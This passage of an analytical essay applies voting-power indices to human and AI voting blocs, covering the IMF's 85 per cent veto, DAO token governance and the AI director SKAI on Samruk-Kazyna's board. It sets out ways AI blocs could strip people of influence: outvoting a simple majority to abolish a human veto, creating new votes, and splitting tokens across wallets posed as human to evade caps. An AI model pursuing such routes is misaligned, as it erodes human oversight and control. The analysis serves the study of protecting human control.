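People's power varies widely around these averages, depending on how the AI blocs divide the remaining votes. With 10 per cent of the votes and two AI blocs, people have a third of the power in one division out of nine and none in the rest. With 24 per cent and three AI blocs, they have no power in about 35 per cent of the divisions, almost always because one AI bloc has a majority by itself. In fewer than one division in a thousand are the three AI blocs so evenly matched that any two can outvote everyone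 else. The zero in the equal-bloc table is correct for equal blocs, but it would be a poor guide to a body whose AI blocs were only similar in size.

Treating all divisions as equally likely is a strong assumption, because it often produces one very large bloc. Boratyn and colleagues worked out the three-voter case, in which no voter's share is fixed in advance. With a quota just above one half, their formulas imply that one voter has an outright majority in three-quarters of all divisions, and the voters are equally powerful in the rest. On average, the largest voter has 61 per cent of the votes but 83 per cent of the normalised Banzhaf power. The equal-bloc model could be more accurate if competition kept AI blocs at similar sizes, but if one AI developer pulled far ahead, people's expected power would be lower than either calculation suggests.

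When there are many voters, each voter's power is often closer to its share of the votes. Jelnov and Tauman also studied 26 Dutch elections since 1918 and found that, in parliaments with at least ten parties, a party's Shapley-Shubik power was on average close to its share of the vote. In *Shapley Values in Weighted Voting Games with Random Weights*, Filmus, Oren and Soundararajan (2016) drew each voter's weight at random from the same range. In their simulations with 20 voters, the largest voter had about 10 per cent of the power on average and the smallest about half of 1 per cent, at almost any quota, which is close to their average shares of the total weight.

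A large human bloc can still have more than its proportional share of power against many small AI blocs. These findings do not rule that out, because the Dutch parties and the simulated voters all faced others of broadly comparable size. If a bloc keeps 40 per cent of the votes while its opponents become ever smaller, its expected index approaches 0.67, as the last column of the table shows.

### Small changes to the quota

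Changing the quota by a few points can matter as much as changing the shares. The next table returns to three equal AI blocs.

| Votes needed | Human index with 24% | Human index with 30% |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50% | 0 | 1/2 |
| At least 51% | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| At least 54% | 1/4 | 1/4 |

A quota of 51 per cent gives the human bloc with 24 per cent of the votes some influence. Two AI blocs together have only 50.7 per cent, so a proposal now needs three of the four blocs to pass. A quota of 54 per cent reduces the influence of the human bloc with 30 per cent, because people and one AI bloc have only 53.3 per cent and now need a second AI bloc. The same rise in the quota can therefore help or harm people, depending on how many votes they have. At much higher quotas, a small bloc may be able to block every proposal.

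Similar jumps occur in larger bodies. Boratyn and colleagues plot the power of six voters whose shares amount to 147, 87, 57, 37, 22 and 10 of 360 votes, and the results are highly erratic as the quota changes. The smallest voter is a dummy when a proposal needs 181 votes, the smallest possible majority. It gains a little power when a proposal needs 182, because the second, third and fourth largest voters together have 181 votes, one short of the quota.

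*Power Distribution in Randomized Weighted Voting* (Oren, Filmus and colleagues, 2014) found a regular pattern behind many of these jumps. In its simulated elections, each of 10,000 people picked one of 30 parties at random, so the parties ended up nearly equal in size. At most quotas, all the parties had nearly the same Shapley-Shubik power. Differences appeared when the quota was close to a whole multiple of the average party size, because a slight difference in size could then decide whether a coalition won. At low multiples, the weakest party's expected power was about half of an equal share. When there were many parties, the effect faded at quotas near 50 per cent.

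The same pattern appears when a human bloc with 24 per cent of the votes faces three equal AI blocs. The average bloc has 25 per cent, so the quota for a simple majority is almost exactly the combined share of two average blocs. With only four blocs, the effect does not fade when the quota is near 50 per cent, and the human bloc has no power, though it is only slightly smaller than the others.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1961 that these gains and losses cancel out over the full range of quotas. As Jelnov and Tauman report the result, if the quota is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and all the votes, each voter's expected Shapley-Shubik index equals its share of the votes. When votes are added up one voter at a time, in any order, a voter with 24 per cent of the votes moves the total past 24 per cent of the possible quotas, and it is pivotal if the actual quota is one of them. The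 human bloc in the example has an index of 1/4 at 96 per cent of all quotas and zero at the other 4 per cent, so its average index is exactly 24 per cent. It has no power in three narrow bands of quotas, one of which, from 49.3 to 50.7 per cent, contains the simple majority.

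## The IMF's 85 percent rule: a small share that can block

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial difficulty. Its 191 member countries hold unequal numbers of votes, and some of its most important decisions need 85 per cent of the total. The United States has about 16.5 per cent. The other 190 members together have about 83.5 per cent, so they cannot make such a decision without it.

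The IMF calls a member's financial contribution its "quota", which also affects how much the member can borrow. To avoid confusion, Petróczy (2026) uses "threshold" for the share of votes a proposal needs to pass in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*.

A member's votes depend mostly on its quota. Every member has the same number of basic votes, plus one vote for each 100,000 special drawing rights of quota. (The special drawing right is the IMF's unit of account, based on five major currencies.) According to the IMF, basic votes make up 5.502 per cent of the total, or about 1,450 per member. Tuvalu has the fewest votes, 1,477, and nearly all of them are basic votes. The United States has 831,394. Because basic votes slightly favour small countries, the United States' share of the votes is smaller than its share of the quotas, which is about 17.4 per cent.

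Any group with more than 15 per cent of the votes can block an 85 per cent decision. Japan, China and Germany could block one together, with 17.5 per cent, but only the United States can do it alone. The American share was 17.0 per cent before a round of reforms that began in 2006 and 16.5 per cent under the changes agreed in 2010 (IMF 2010), so the United States kept its power to block.

### Which decisions need 85 per cent

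The Board of Governors, on which each country has one governor, usually decides by simple majority. Decisions that need 85 per cent of the votes include amendments to the IMF's founding treaty and changes to members' quotas. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2014) describes a package of reforms from December 2010, key parts of which needed acceptance by three-fifths of the members, with 85 per cent of the votes. According to the IMF, the treaty amendment in that package came into force in January 2016, shortly after the US Congress approved the reforms.

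In December 2023 the governors proposed raising every member's quota by half, but the increase takes effect only if members with 85 per cent of all quotas consent. By late October 2025, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas under the Sixteenth* (2025), 132 members with 72.78 per cent had consented. The United States had not, and without it the total would have reached only about 82.6 per cent even if the other 58 remaining members had all consented.

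The IMF's Executive Board, which handles day-to-day business, can extend the deadline by a simple majority of the votes cast. In May 2026 it extended the deadline again, to 15 November 2026, according to a 2026 IMF paper. Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, had said in April she was optimistic about Congress, as Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *US Treasury's Bessent repeats calls for IMF and World Bank to drop*. In mid-October the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he was still working to secure approval, according to IANS's *US urges stronger IMF role against 'distortionary policies', calls end of World*.

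This increase would not change any member's share of the votes. In *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, Nordquist and Christoph (2024) expected 2028 to bring the first chance since 2010 for a significant shift. They named American and Japanese reluctance to give China a larger role as an obstacle. In its principles for future reviews, published in April 2026, the IMF (2026) advised against "excessive change" in any member's quota share in a single review. Members still have to agree on a new formula for setting quotas.

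The American veto therefore looks secure. For the American share to fall to 15 per cent, the other members' votes would have to grow by about 12 per cent while America's stayed the same. That would require changes to quotas, which the United States can block.

### How the threshold changes each member's power

Petróczy calculated the normalised Banzhaf index of all 191 members at every threshold from 50 to 87 per cent and compared each member's index with its share of the votes. Petróczy left out the Shapley-Shubik index because the economist Dennis Leech had found that it tends to understate the influence of the largest member in bodies like the IMF.

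| Member | Normalised index at 50%, % | Normalised index at 85%, % | Share of votes, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.26 | 2.90 | 16.49 |
| Japan | 5.54 | 2.90 | 6.14 |
| Italy | 2.78 | 2.81 | 3.02 |
| Brazil | 2.05 | 2.58 | 2.22 |
| Iceland | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| Tuvalu | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

With a 50 per cent threshold, the United States has much more power than its share of the votes, and the other large members have slightly less than theirs. Power and votes match most closely at a threshold of 58 or 59 per cent, depending on how one measures the gap. At 58 per cent, the United States has a power index of 16.93 per cent, and no member's power differs from its share of the votes by more than about 3 per cent of that share.

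Petróczy treats the quota increase proposed in 2023 as in force since the end of 2024, but IMF papers contradict this. The discrepancy hardly affects the results, because an equal percentage increase for every member would not change their shares.

A higher threshold also makes it harder to pass anything. Petróczy measures this with Coleman's "power of the body to act", the proportion of all possible coalitions that win. This proportion is about 50 per cent under a simple majority and falls to 26 per cent at a threshold of 58 per cent.

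Under the 85 per cent rule, the United States and Japan have the same normalised index, although only the United States has a veto. A normalised index cannot show a gain or loss that all members share, but Coleman's measures of the power to prevent action and the power to initiate it can.

### Preventing a decision and initiating one

Let W be the number of winning coalitions, L the number of losing coalitions, and c the number of winning coalitions in which a particular member is critical. Coleman's three measures are then:

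Power to prevent action = c / W

Power to initiate action = c / L

Power of the body to act = W / (W + L)

A member's power to initiate equals its power to prevent multiplied by W/L, the ratio of winning to losing coalitions. Under a simple majority, about half of all coalitions win, so the two powers are almost equal. As the threshold rises, some winning coalitions become losing ones and W/L falls. Because the power to prevent cannot exceed 1, no member's power to initiate can exceed W/L, however many votes it has.

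Petróczy did not calculate the powers to prevent and initiate, but the published indices allow an estimate. At 85 per cent, every winning coalition includes the United States, so its power to prevent is exactly 1. Another member's power to prevent is therefore its index divided by the American index. The 50 per cent column below relies on a rough calculation that the United States is critical in three-quarters of winning coalitions under a simple majority.

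| Member | Power to prevent at 50% | Power to prevent at 85% |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.75 | 1 |
| Japan | 0.18 | Nearly 1 |
| Italy | 0.09 | 0.97 |
| Brazil | 0.07 | 0.89 |
| Iceland | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| Tuvalu | 0.001 | 0.02 |

The higher threshold makes Iceland and Tuvalu many times more likely to be critical to a winning coalition, but they still rarely are. It also sharply reduces every member's power to initiate. By a rough estimate, fewer than one coalition in 100,000 wins at 85 per cent, so even the United States' power to initiate falls from about 0.75 to less than 0.00001.

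These figures, like the Banzhaf index, are calculated as if each country voted by coin toss, although governments negotiate before they vote. This exaggerates Japan's power to prevent, because when countries vote at random, the few coalitions that reach 85 per cent almost always do so narrowly and would fail without Japan. But if every other member supports a proposal, the United States can block it and Japan cannot.

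### An 85 per cent threshold for people and AI systems

The same threshold would give a shrinking human bloc a veto that it would not have under majority rule. Suppose a proposal needs at least 85 per cent of the votes, and a human bloc with 16 per cent faces three AI blocs with 28 per cent each. The AI blocs together have 84 per cent, one point short, so a proposal needs all four blocs. Each bloc therefore has a veto and a Shapley-Shubik index of 1/4.

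If the human share falls to 14 per cent, the AI blocs have 86 per cent and can pass anything without human votes. The human index drops to 0, and each AI bloc's index rises to 1/3. The human veto ends at exactly 15 per cent, because the AI blocs then have the 85 per cent they need.

| Human share | Smallest winning coalition | Human Shapley-Shubik index | Human power to prevent | Human power to initiate |
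|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% or more | People alone | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 77.5% to just under 85% | People and any one AI bloc | 3/4 | 1 | 7/9 |
| 55% to just under 77.5% | People and any two AI blocs | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| Over 15% to just under 55% | People and all three AI blocs | 1/4 | 1 | 1/15 |
| 15% or less | The three AI blocs | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under the 85 per cent threshold, people with 54 per cent of the votes have no more power than people with 16 per cent. Under a simple majority, people with 54 per cent would decide every vote, and those with 16 per cent would have no power. The higher threshold therefore helps people if their share falls below a quarter, but greatly reduces their power while they have a majority. A human bloc that adopted the rule early would give up control in return for a veto later.

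A human bloc with more than 15 per cent of the votes can stop any proposal, even if every AI system votes the same way. The number and size of the AI blocs affect the human bloc's index but not this veto. Below 15 per cent, the human bloc loses its veto, and its influence depends on how the AI votes are divided. With 14 per cent against six equal AI blocs, it can still complete a winning coalition when exactly one AI bloc is opposed, and its index is 1/7, the same as each AI bloc's.

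### How much protection a veto gives

The main advantage of a human veto is that it doesn't depend on finding an AI ally, but it could also give people something to bargain with. GZERO Media's *The IMF has survived Trump’s hostility toward global institutions* reports that the IMF merged its climate and gender units into a broader department and appointed Bessent's former chief of staff to its second-highest post. Both changes suited Washington, and neither was a quota change or a treaty amendment. But the United States is also the IMF's largest contributor and could leave, so it is hard to know how much of this influence comes from the veto.

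However, a veto can only keep things as they are. If the existing rules already allow AI systems to take over people's work, as in the scenario that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people need to pass new rules. In the example with 16 per cent, each AI bloc also has a veto, so any of them could stop people from introducing a protection or shutting down a harmful system.

A veto is also little help when the harm comes from doing nothing. The IMF's quota increase was still not in force almost three years after the governors proposed it. The Fund has coped so far by prolonging temporary loans from member countries, and it described its resources as adequate in its 2025 paper. In an emergency without such a stopgap, a blocked decision could do much more harm.

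One remedy would be to change the default so that blocking a decision ends an AI system's authority instead of preserving it. If that authority expired every year unless 85 per cent of the votes renewed it, a human bloc with 16 per cent could end it by refusing to renew it. This would only work for powers that people could take back in practice, and a single AI bloc could also end an arrangement that people wanted to keep.

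The threshold also needs protection. At the IMF, amending the founding treaty takes 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States can block changes to the rule that gives it a veto. If a simple majority could change the threshold in the human example, two AI blocs with 56 per cent of the votes together could abolish the human veto. If a simple majority could create new votes, the blocs might not need to change the threshold. With 16 human votes out of 100, seven new votes for AI systems would cut the human share to just under 15 per cent, which is too small for a veto.

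People would also have to stay united. If one of the 16 human votes went to a proposal backed by all three AI blocs, the proposal would have the 85 votes it needed.

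## Token-weighted organisations: one large bloc among many small holders

A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group that makes decisions by online vote. Its rules are written into programs on a blockchain, a shared database that no single party controls. Members usually have one vote for each token they own, and in most DAOs anyone can buy tokens. DAOs run lending services and currency exchanges, and together manage billions of dollars.

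Votes in a DAO usually belong to wallets, not to identified people, so an AI system can hold them as easily as a person can. A DAO may also have thousands of members with tiny holdings. The power of a large AI bloc then depends on how these small holders behave, and the Shapley-Shubik and Banzhaf indices give very different values for it.

### Who has the votes

In most large DAOs, a few members have most of the votes. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 DAOs on the Ethereum blockchain, using records from September 2025. In 39 of them, the ten largest token holders had more than half of the voting power.

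The rules of DAOs add to this concentration. Thirty-six of the 48 DAOs count only the votes of members who register, and on average the owners of 21 per cent of eligible tokens had registered. Some DAOs also make voters lock up their tokens, in a few cases for up to four years. Many members avoid this by giving their tokens to an intermediary, which locks them up, passes on most of the profits and keeps the votes. One intermediary had 53 per cent of the voting power in Curve, and others had 57 per cent in Angle and 65 per cent in Balancer. Under majority rule, each could decide every vote alone, which would make every other member a dummy.

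Members can also delegate their votes. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (Messias and Ide, 2025) reports that controlling half of all delegated votes took 16 delegates in Uniswap, 13 in Compound and one in the Ethereum Name Service.

Turnout is very low. Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Concave is the New Linear*, cite a 2024 study which found that members use only about 5 per cent of circulating tokens in a typical vote. This greatly helps any bloc that always votes. If a bloc has a share w of the tokens and the owners of a fraction t of the other tokens vote, then:

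Bloc's share of the votes cast = w / [w + t × (1 − w)]

If a bloc votes all of its 5 per cent of the tokens, and holders of the remaining tokens vote only 5 per cent of theirs, the bloc has 51 per cent of the votes cast. Many DAOs set a minimum turnout, which could stop such a bloc from passing proposals alone. But an AI system that held the bloc and voted on everything would still have far more influence than its share of the tokens suggests.

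### What AI voters have done so far

The largest test of an AI voter in DAOs was a simulation. In *DAO-AI*, Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues (2025) gave a language model 3,383 past proposals from eight DAOs, along with data on forum discussions, earlier votes and market prices. They told it to choose the option that would most help the organisation grow in the long run. The model's choice matched the actual result 92.5 per cent of the time, compared with 76.6 per cent for the average human voter.

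Most of these votes were easy to predict, because the winning option received 94 per cent of the votes on average. On the 156 proposals where it received 60 per cent or less, the AI's choice matched the result only 54.2 per cent of the time. Seeing how voting was going made little difference overall, as the AI still matched 91.7 per cent of results without that information or the forum discussions. Its choices were not clearly better than people's. The token's price rose after about half of the decisions the AI supported, which was similar to the rate for the decisions the DAOs actually made.

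The AI's votes did not count, so it had no power over these results, however often it agreed with them. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Web 4.0*, reviewed five systems for using AI in DAO governance, including this one, and found that none had run in a working DAO with real stakes.

Other plans would have AI systems vote on behalf of individual members. The NEAR Foundation, which supports the NEAR blockchain, has planned such AI delegates. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed in February 2026 that people use personal AI models to help them vote. If each AI delegate followed its owner's views, the main effect would be higher turnout. But many owners would probably have no view on a technical proposal. If their delegates all ran on the same model and relied on its judgement, thousands of small holders could vote as one large bloc.

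### The power of one large bloc

Suppose an AI bloc has a share w of the votes, people have the rest in countless tiny holdings, and a proposal needs more than half of all votes to pass. To find the bloc's Shapley-Shubik index, imagine all the voters joining a coalition in random order. The share of votes held by people who join before the bloc is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1 − w.

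The bloc is pivotal if that total is between 1/2 − w and 1/2, a range of length w. Dividing w by 1 − w gives the bloc's index, for w up to one half:

Shapley-Shubik index of the bloc = w / (1 − w)

If the bloc has more than half of the votes, its index is 1. Petróczy credits the formula to a 1978 paper by Norman Shapiro and Lloyd Shapley. The same formula gives the average power of a human bloc facing very many AI blocs in the earlier illustrations, but here people are the small holders.

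| AI bloc's share | AI bloc's power | People's share | People's combined power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 90% | 0.89 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 80% | 0.75 |
| 30% | 0.43 | 70% | 0.57 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 60% | 0.33 |
| 45% | 0.82 | 55% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 0 |

When the AI bloc has 40 per cent of the votes, people have the other 60 per cent but only a third of the power. Their power falls faster as their share shrinks. When their share drops from 90 to 80 per cent, they lose about a sixth of their power, but when it drops from 60 to 55 per cent, they lose almost half.

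People can do better with fewer votes if the AI votes are divided. Suppose two separate AI blocs hold 30 per cent each and scattered people hold the other 40 per cent. When half the human votes have joined, they make up 20 per cent of all votes. If exactly one AI bloc has also joined by then, the total is 50 per cent and the next person to join is pivotal. Each AI bloc is equally likely to join before or after this point, so the chance that a person is pivotal is 1/2. Otherwise, one of the AI blocs is pivotal.

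People have half of the power with 40 per cent of the votes, and each AI bloc has a quarter of the power. If the two AI blocs voted together, they would have 60 per cent of the votes and people would have no power.

### Why the Banzhaf index disagrees

The Banzhaf index can be close to 1, which indicates almost complete control, even for a small bloc. Suppose an AI bloc has 5 per cent of the votes and 1,000 people share the rest equally. The bloc's Shapley-Shubik index is about 0.05, but its Banzhaf index is about 0.9.

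The Banzhaf index treats each person's vote as a coin toss. The AI bloc has as many votes as about 53 people, so it decides the result whenever the gap between people voting for and against is smaller than 53. The gap between heads and tails in 1,000 tosses has a standard deviation of about 32 (the square root of 1,000), so it is smaller than 53 about 90 per cent of the time.

If small holders vote independently and are equally likely to vote yes or no, the typical gap between their yes and no votes grows with the square root of their number. When four times as many vote, the gap doubles, so it is half as large relative to the total. A bloc with a fixed share of the votes therefore decides more results as the number of small holders grows. If the bloc holds a share w and n people split the rest equally, its Banzhaf index is roughly the probability that a standard normal variable falls within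 w√n / (1 − w) of zero.

| Number of people | Banzhaf index of a 5% bloc | Shapley-Shubik index of a 5% bloc |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | More than 0.999 | 0.05 |

Petróczy calculates that a voter with 20 per cent of the votes has a normalised Banzhaf index of 48 per cent when 50 small voters share the rest, and 99.9 per cent when 300 do. The large voter's Shapley-Shubik index stays close to 25 per cent.

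If n people vote independently, one person's chance of deciding the result falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Lionel Penrose concluded from this square-root law that a country with four times the population of another should have only twice as many votes in an international assembly. Petróczy cites later work by Sascha Kurz and colleagues, which found that this is fair only if people do vote independently. If voters within a country tend to lean the same way, votes in proportion to population are fairer.

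### Do small holders vote independently?

Andrew Gelman, Jonathan Katz and Joseph Bafumi tested the coin-toss assumption in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*. The assumption implies that percentage margins are much narrower in large electorates than in small ones, but they found no such pattern in American and European elections. One voter's chance of deciding the result fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of voters, rather than the 1/√n that the assumption implies. The Banzhaf index therefore greatly overstates how often large elections are close. A likely reason is that voters respond to the same parties, candidates and news.

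The AI bloc has much less influence if the small holders have even a modest tendency to vote alike. Suppose that the 1,000 people all have the same probability of voting yes, which varies from one proposal to the next around an average of 50 per cent. If the standard deviation of that probability is 5 percentage points, the bloc with 5 per cent of the votes decides about 38 per cent of results, instead of the 90 per cent it decides when the probability is always 50 per cent. If it is 10 points, the bloc decides about a fifth.

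If the common probability that each small holder votes yes is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, a bloc with a share w of the tokens decides w/(1 − w) of results, which is its Shapley-Shubik index. The Banzhaf and Shapley-Shubik indices differ because they assume different levels of correlation between small holders' votes.

DAO votes are far more lopsided than coin tosses would produce. In Capponi and colleagues' data, the winning option received at least 99 per cent of the votes in about half of all cases. If a proposal passes by 94 per cent to 6, a bloc on the winning side can reverse the result by switching sides only if it has more than 44 per cent of the votes cast. However, these figures include large holders' votes, so they don't show how small holders would divide without them. Members may also hold back proposals they expect to lose.

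Dennis Leech, however, found that the Shapley-Shubik index tends to understate the largest member's influence. His data came from British companies, many of which had a few large shareholders and many small ones. The Banzhaf index was a much better guide to the large shareholders' power.

Low turnout could explain part of Leech's result, without assuming that shareholders vote at random. Suppose a shareholder with 30 per cent of the votes always uses them, but the owners of only half of the other shares vote. The large shareholder then has 46 per cent of the votes cast, and its Shapley-Shubik index rises from 0.43 to 0.86.

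DAOs resemble companies in their ownership and low turnout, but their small holders may not vote independently. For an AI bloc in a DAO, the w/(1 − w) formula is probably a better starting point than the Banzhaf index, as long as w is the bloc's share of the votes cast and no other holder is very large.

### A cap on AI votes

Xia and colleagues propose capping AI systems' combined share of a DAO's voting power at a fixed fraction, so that decisions reflect what people want. They call this "bounded influence" but do not specify the fraction. According to their review, no DAO enforces such a limit.

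However, capping a bloc's share of the votes does not limit its influence to the same share. The table shows the power of a single AI bloc that has as many votes as the cap allows, under majority rule and with everyone voting.

| Cap on AI votes | AI power if all people vote as one bloc | Shapley-Shubik index if people are scattered | Banzhaf index against 1,000 independent people |
|---|---|---|---|
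| 1% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| 5% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.91 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.25 | Almost 1 |
| 33⅓% | 0 | 0.50 | Almost 1 |

Any cap below one half guarantees that people can outvote the AI systems if they all vote the same way. If the people are many small holders voting separately, a cap of one third gives the AI bloc half the power on the Shapley-Shubik index. Limiting its power to a third would require a cap of one quarter.

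No fixed cap on the AI bloc's share of tokens will limit its power as measured by the Banzhaf index, because that power keeps growing as more small holders join. To stop the bloc from deciding more than a tenth of results, the cap would have to be about 0.4 per cent with 1,000 independent people and 0.04 per cent with 100,000. These caps are probably far stricter than necessary, because they assume that each person votes as if by tossing a coin.

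Low turnout is a more practical problem. If AI systems hold 20 per cent of all votes and always use them, while other holders cast only 5 per cent of theirs, the AI systems account for 83 per cent of the votes cast. A cap would protect people much better if it applied to the votes cast on each proposal rather than to all votes. Even then, a united AI bloc with 20 per cent could block any decision that needed 85 per cent, as the United States can block such decisions at the IMF.

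A DAO would also have to decide which votes count as AI votes. If most members used personal AI delegates that followed their instructions, a cap on all votes cast by AI systems would prevent many of those members' votes from counting. But if the delegates' votes counted as human votes, one company's model could direct most of the votes without breaching the cap.

Enforcement would be difficult too. Xia and colleagues point out that a DAO would need a reliable way to tell AI voters from people and to stop one voter from posing as many. No current technical standard guarantees this.

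### One owner with several identities

Anyone can create new blockchain wallets, so one owner can appear to be many voters. If each token carries one vote, splitting tokens between wallets doesn't add any votes. An owner who divides 40 per cent of the tokens between two wallets still has 40 per cent of the votes and can cast them together.

Splitting can change the owner's measured power, though. A single bloc with 40 per cent has a Shapley-Shubik index of 2/3 against scattered small holders. An analyst who mistook the two wallets for separate voters would give each an index of 2/9, or 4/9 in total, and so understate the power of an owner who still controls both.

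If the wallets passed to separate owners who voted independently, the fall from 2/3 to 4/9 would be real. In other cases, splitting votes raises measured power. In the game [5; 3, 3, 1, 1, 1] from the opening section, the three small voters have 40 per cent of the power when they vote separately but only a third as a bloc.

Under some voting rules, splitting also creates extra votes. Some DAOs have considered a form of quadratic voting in which a wallet's votes equal the square root of its tokens, which is meant to limit the influence of large holders. A wallet with 10,000 tokens has 100 votes. If its owner spreads the tokens evenly over 100 wallets, each has 10 votes, for a total of 1,000. Splitting a holding into n equal wallets multiplies its votes by √n.

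Fees for using each wallet do not solve the problem, as Bennett and colleagues prove. Suppose that an owner has A tokens to spend and that each wallet costs c tokens in fees. With n wallets, each contains A/n − c tokens after fees, so the owner has n × √(A/n − c) votes. This is greatest when n is A/(2c), which gives:

Most votes from A tokens = A / (2√c)

Splitting tokens can make an owner's votes proportional to their tokens, so the square-root rule no longer gives large owners fewer votes per token. Higher fees reduce the votes per token, but the votes stay proportional. Splitting too far reduces an owner's votes because the fees use up tokens. If each token carries one vote, any splitting that incurs a fee reduces the owner's votes.

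Bennett and colleagues applied their model to the ten most recent completed proposals in each of five DAOs. If each token carried one vote, an attacker would need tokens worth about 303 million dollars to match all the votes cast on the average Uniswap proposal. Under quadratic voting, an attacker with many wallets would need only about 75,000 dollars, but the same 75,000 dollars in a single wallet would buy 0.4 per cent of the necessary votes. The comparison assumes that genuine voters leave their tokens where they are and that nobody else votes to resist the attack.

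One remedy is to give each verified person a single voting identity, but an attacker could buy other people's identities. Another is to require a second vote in which each token counts once, so the attacker would also need many tokens.

An AI system's owner could get around a cap on AI votes in the same way, by spreading its tokens over many wallets and presenting some of the wallets as human.

### Finding blocs that token counts miss

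One way to detect voters who act together is to study how they vote. *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (Fábrega, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines a bloc as a group of voters with similar interests across a set of votes, whether or not they have the same owner. The method groups voters into blocs and measures how evenly the votes are spread across them. Entropy, a standard measure of this spread, is higher when there are many blocs of similar size.

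For example, suppose that 100 wallets each have 1 per cent of the votes. If they all vote independently, the Shannon entropy of the vote shares is 6.6 bits. If 60 of them always vote together, they count as one bloc with 60 per cent of the votes, and the entropy falls to 3.1 bits. Each wallet holds the same number of tokens in both cases, but in the second the bloc decides every vote under majority rule.

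Fábrega and colleagues list several reasons why voters may act together without sharing an owner. Because votes are often public, members may copy influential colleagues to protect their reputations. Others may sell their votes. Control also becomes more concentrated when many members abstain. If members vote with only half of all tokens, and the smaller holders who vote favour a proposal by two to one, large holders who together hold 12.6 per cent of all tokens can defeat it by voting against it.

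Nobody can observe voters' interests directly, so the method estimates them from records such as past votes. It could detect copies of the same AI model spread over thousands of wallets if they voted alike, but it could also group together people who agreed for their own reasons. When most proposals pass almost unanimously, nearly all voters look alike, so close votes would probably be more informative.

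Entropy also ignores the quota. Two blocs with 51 and 49 per cent of the votes have nearly the maximum entropy for two blocs, yet under majority rule the smaller one is a dummy. A power index can measure that difference, but only if the analyst first works out which wallets vote together.

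## An AI director at Samruk-Kazyna: machine seats that vote alike

Members who tend to vote alike also matter on a small board where each member has one vote, and at least one board already has an AI member. Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, owns much of the country's energy, mining and transport industry. Omirgazy (2026) reported in *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna* that the fund has 96 billion dollars in assets. The government, its only shareholder, elected an AI system called SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence) to the board on 26 September 2025.

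The fund presented SKAI to Kazakhstan's president the following week. Its announcement, *First in the Region* (Samruk-Kazyna, 2025), described SKAI as an independent digital member with voting rights. SKAI uses Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model, and runs in a closed system on a supercomputer owned by Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies. It draws on regulations and on the board's decisions since 2008. Marabai reported in *Your country's sovereign wealth fund, decided by a machine?* that SKAI would vote on strategic, financial and governance matters.

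SKAI first took part in a meeting on 17 October 2025. According to Samruk-Kazyna's *Olzhas Bektenov to Hold a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025), the system presented figures showing that the fund's purchases from domestic producers had risen by 75 per cent in a year, to 721 billion tenge. The account does not describe any vote by SKAI.

The only public evidence of how SKAI votes seems to be a remark by Ablaikhan Ospanov, the fund's head of digitalisation, at a government briefing in January 2026. BAQ.KZ's *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026) quotes him as saying that SKAI gives an opinion on each item, bases its decision on that opinion, and had voted in favour of practically everything, like the other members. He said it had taken part in six meetings, with three to seven items at each, which would make 18 to 42 votes. If the other members all voted in favour too, SKAI's vote didn't change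 any of those results.

The fund does not appear to have published SKAI's individual votes, its opinions or the instructions it runs on. It is also unclear whether anyone can overrule SKAI's vote before the board counts it.

### Whether the vote is legal

Kazakhstan's financial regulator has said that only a natural person can be a company director. An association of minority shareholders asked the regulator about SKAI and published the reply, which the Russian news agency TASS reported in *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО* (January 2026). The regulator said that the rule is mandatory for every joint-stock company, whoever owns it, and that an independent director must be able to exercise professional judgement and bear personal responsibility.

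The fund nevertheless kept SKAI on its board. HKEX's *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, a draft share-listing document for the state railway, describes SKAI more cautiously, as an additional member "on a pilot basis", and does not mention a vote. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, part of its 2025 sustainability report, lists SKAI as an ordinary member and counts four independent directors, all human.

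SKAI's future on the board is uncertain. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's account of a later meeting, *Olzhas Bektenov chairs Samruk-Kazyna Board of Directors meeting*, covers the fund's results for January to July 2026 but doesn't mention SKAI. On 1 December 2026, the president criticised the fund's ineffective boards and gave the government a month to prepare reforms, according to Omirgazy.

### The power of one AI seat

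At the end of 2025, the board had seven human members and SKAI. The board decides by simple majority, according to *Board of Directors and its Committees*, a chapter of Samruk-Kazyna's annual report. If SKAI's vote counts and all eight members vote, a proposal needs five votes. SKAI is decisive when exactly four of the seven people are in favour, which happens in 35 of the 128 possible combinations of their votes. Its Banzhaf index is 0.27 and its Shapley-Shubik index is 1/8, both the same as every other member's.

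With seven people on the board, SKAI can block a proposal but cannot pass one that most of them oppose. If four people are in favour and three against, SKAI can vote against the proposal and create a 4–4 tie, which defeats it unless the chairman has a casting vote. If only three people are in favour, SKAI's support brings the total to four, one short of a majority.

The board had only seven members for a month in spring 2026, after one of the people left on 25 March, according to *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2026), a notice from Kazakhstan's stock exchange, KASE. A proposal then needed four votes, so SKAI could have decided the outcome if the six remaining people had split 3–3. The government elected another person on 24 April, which brought the board back to eight members, according to KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed*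 (2026).

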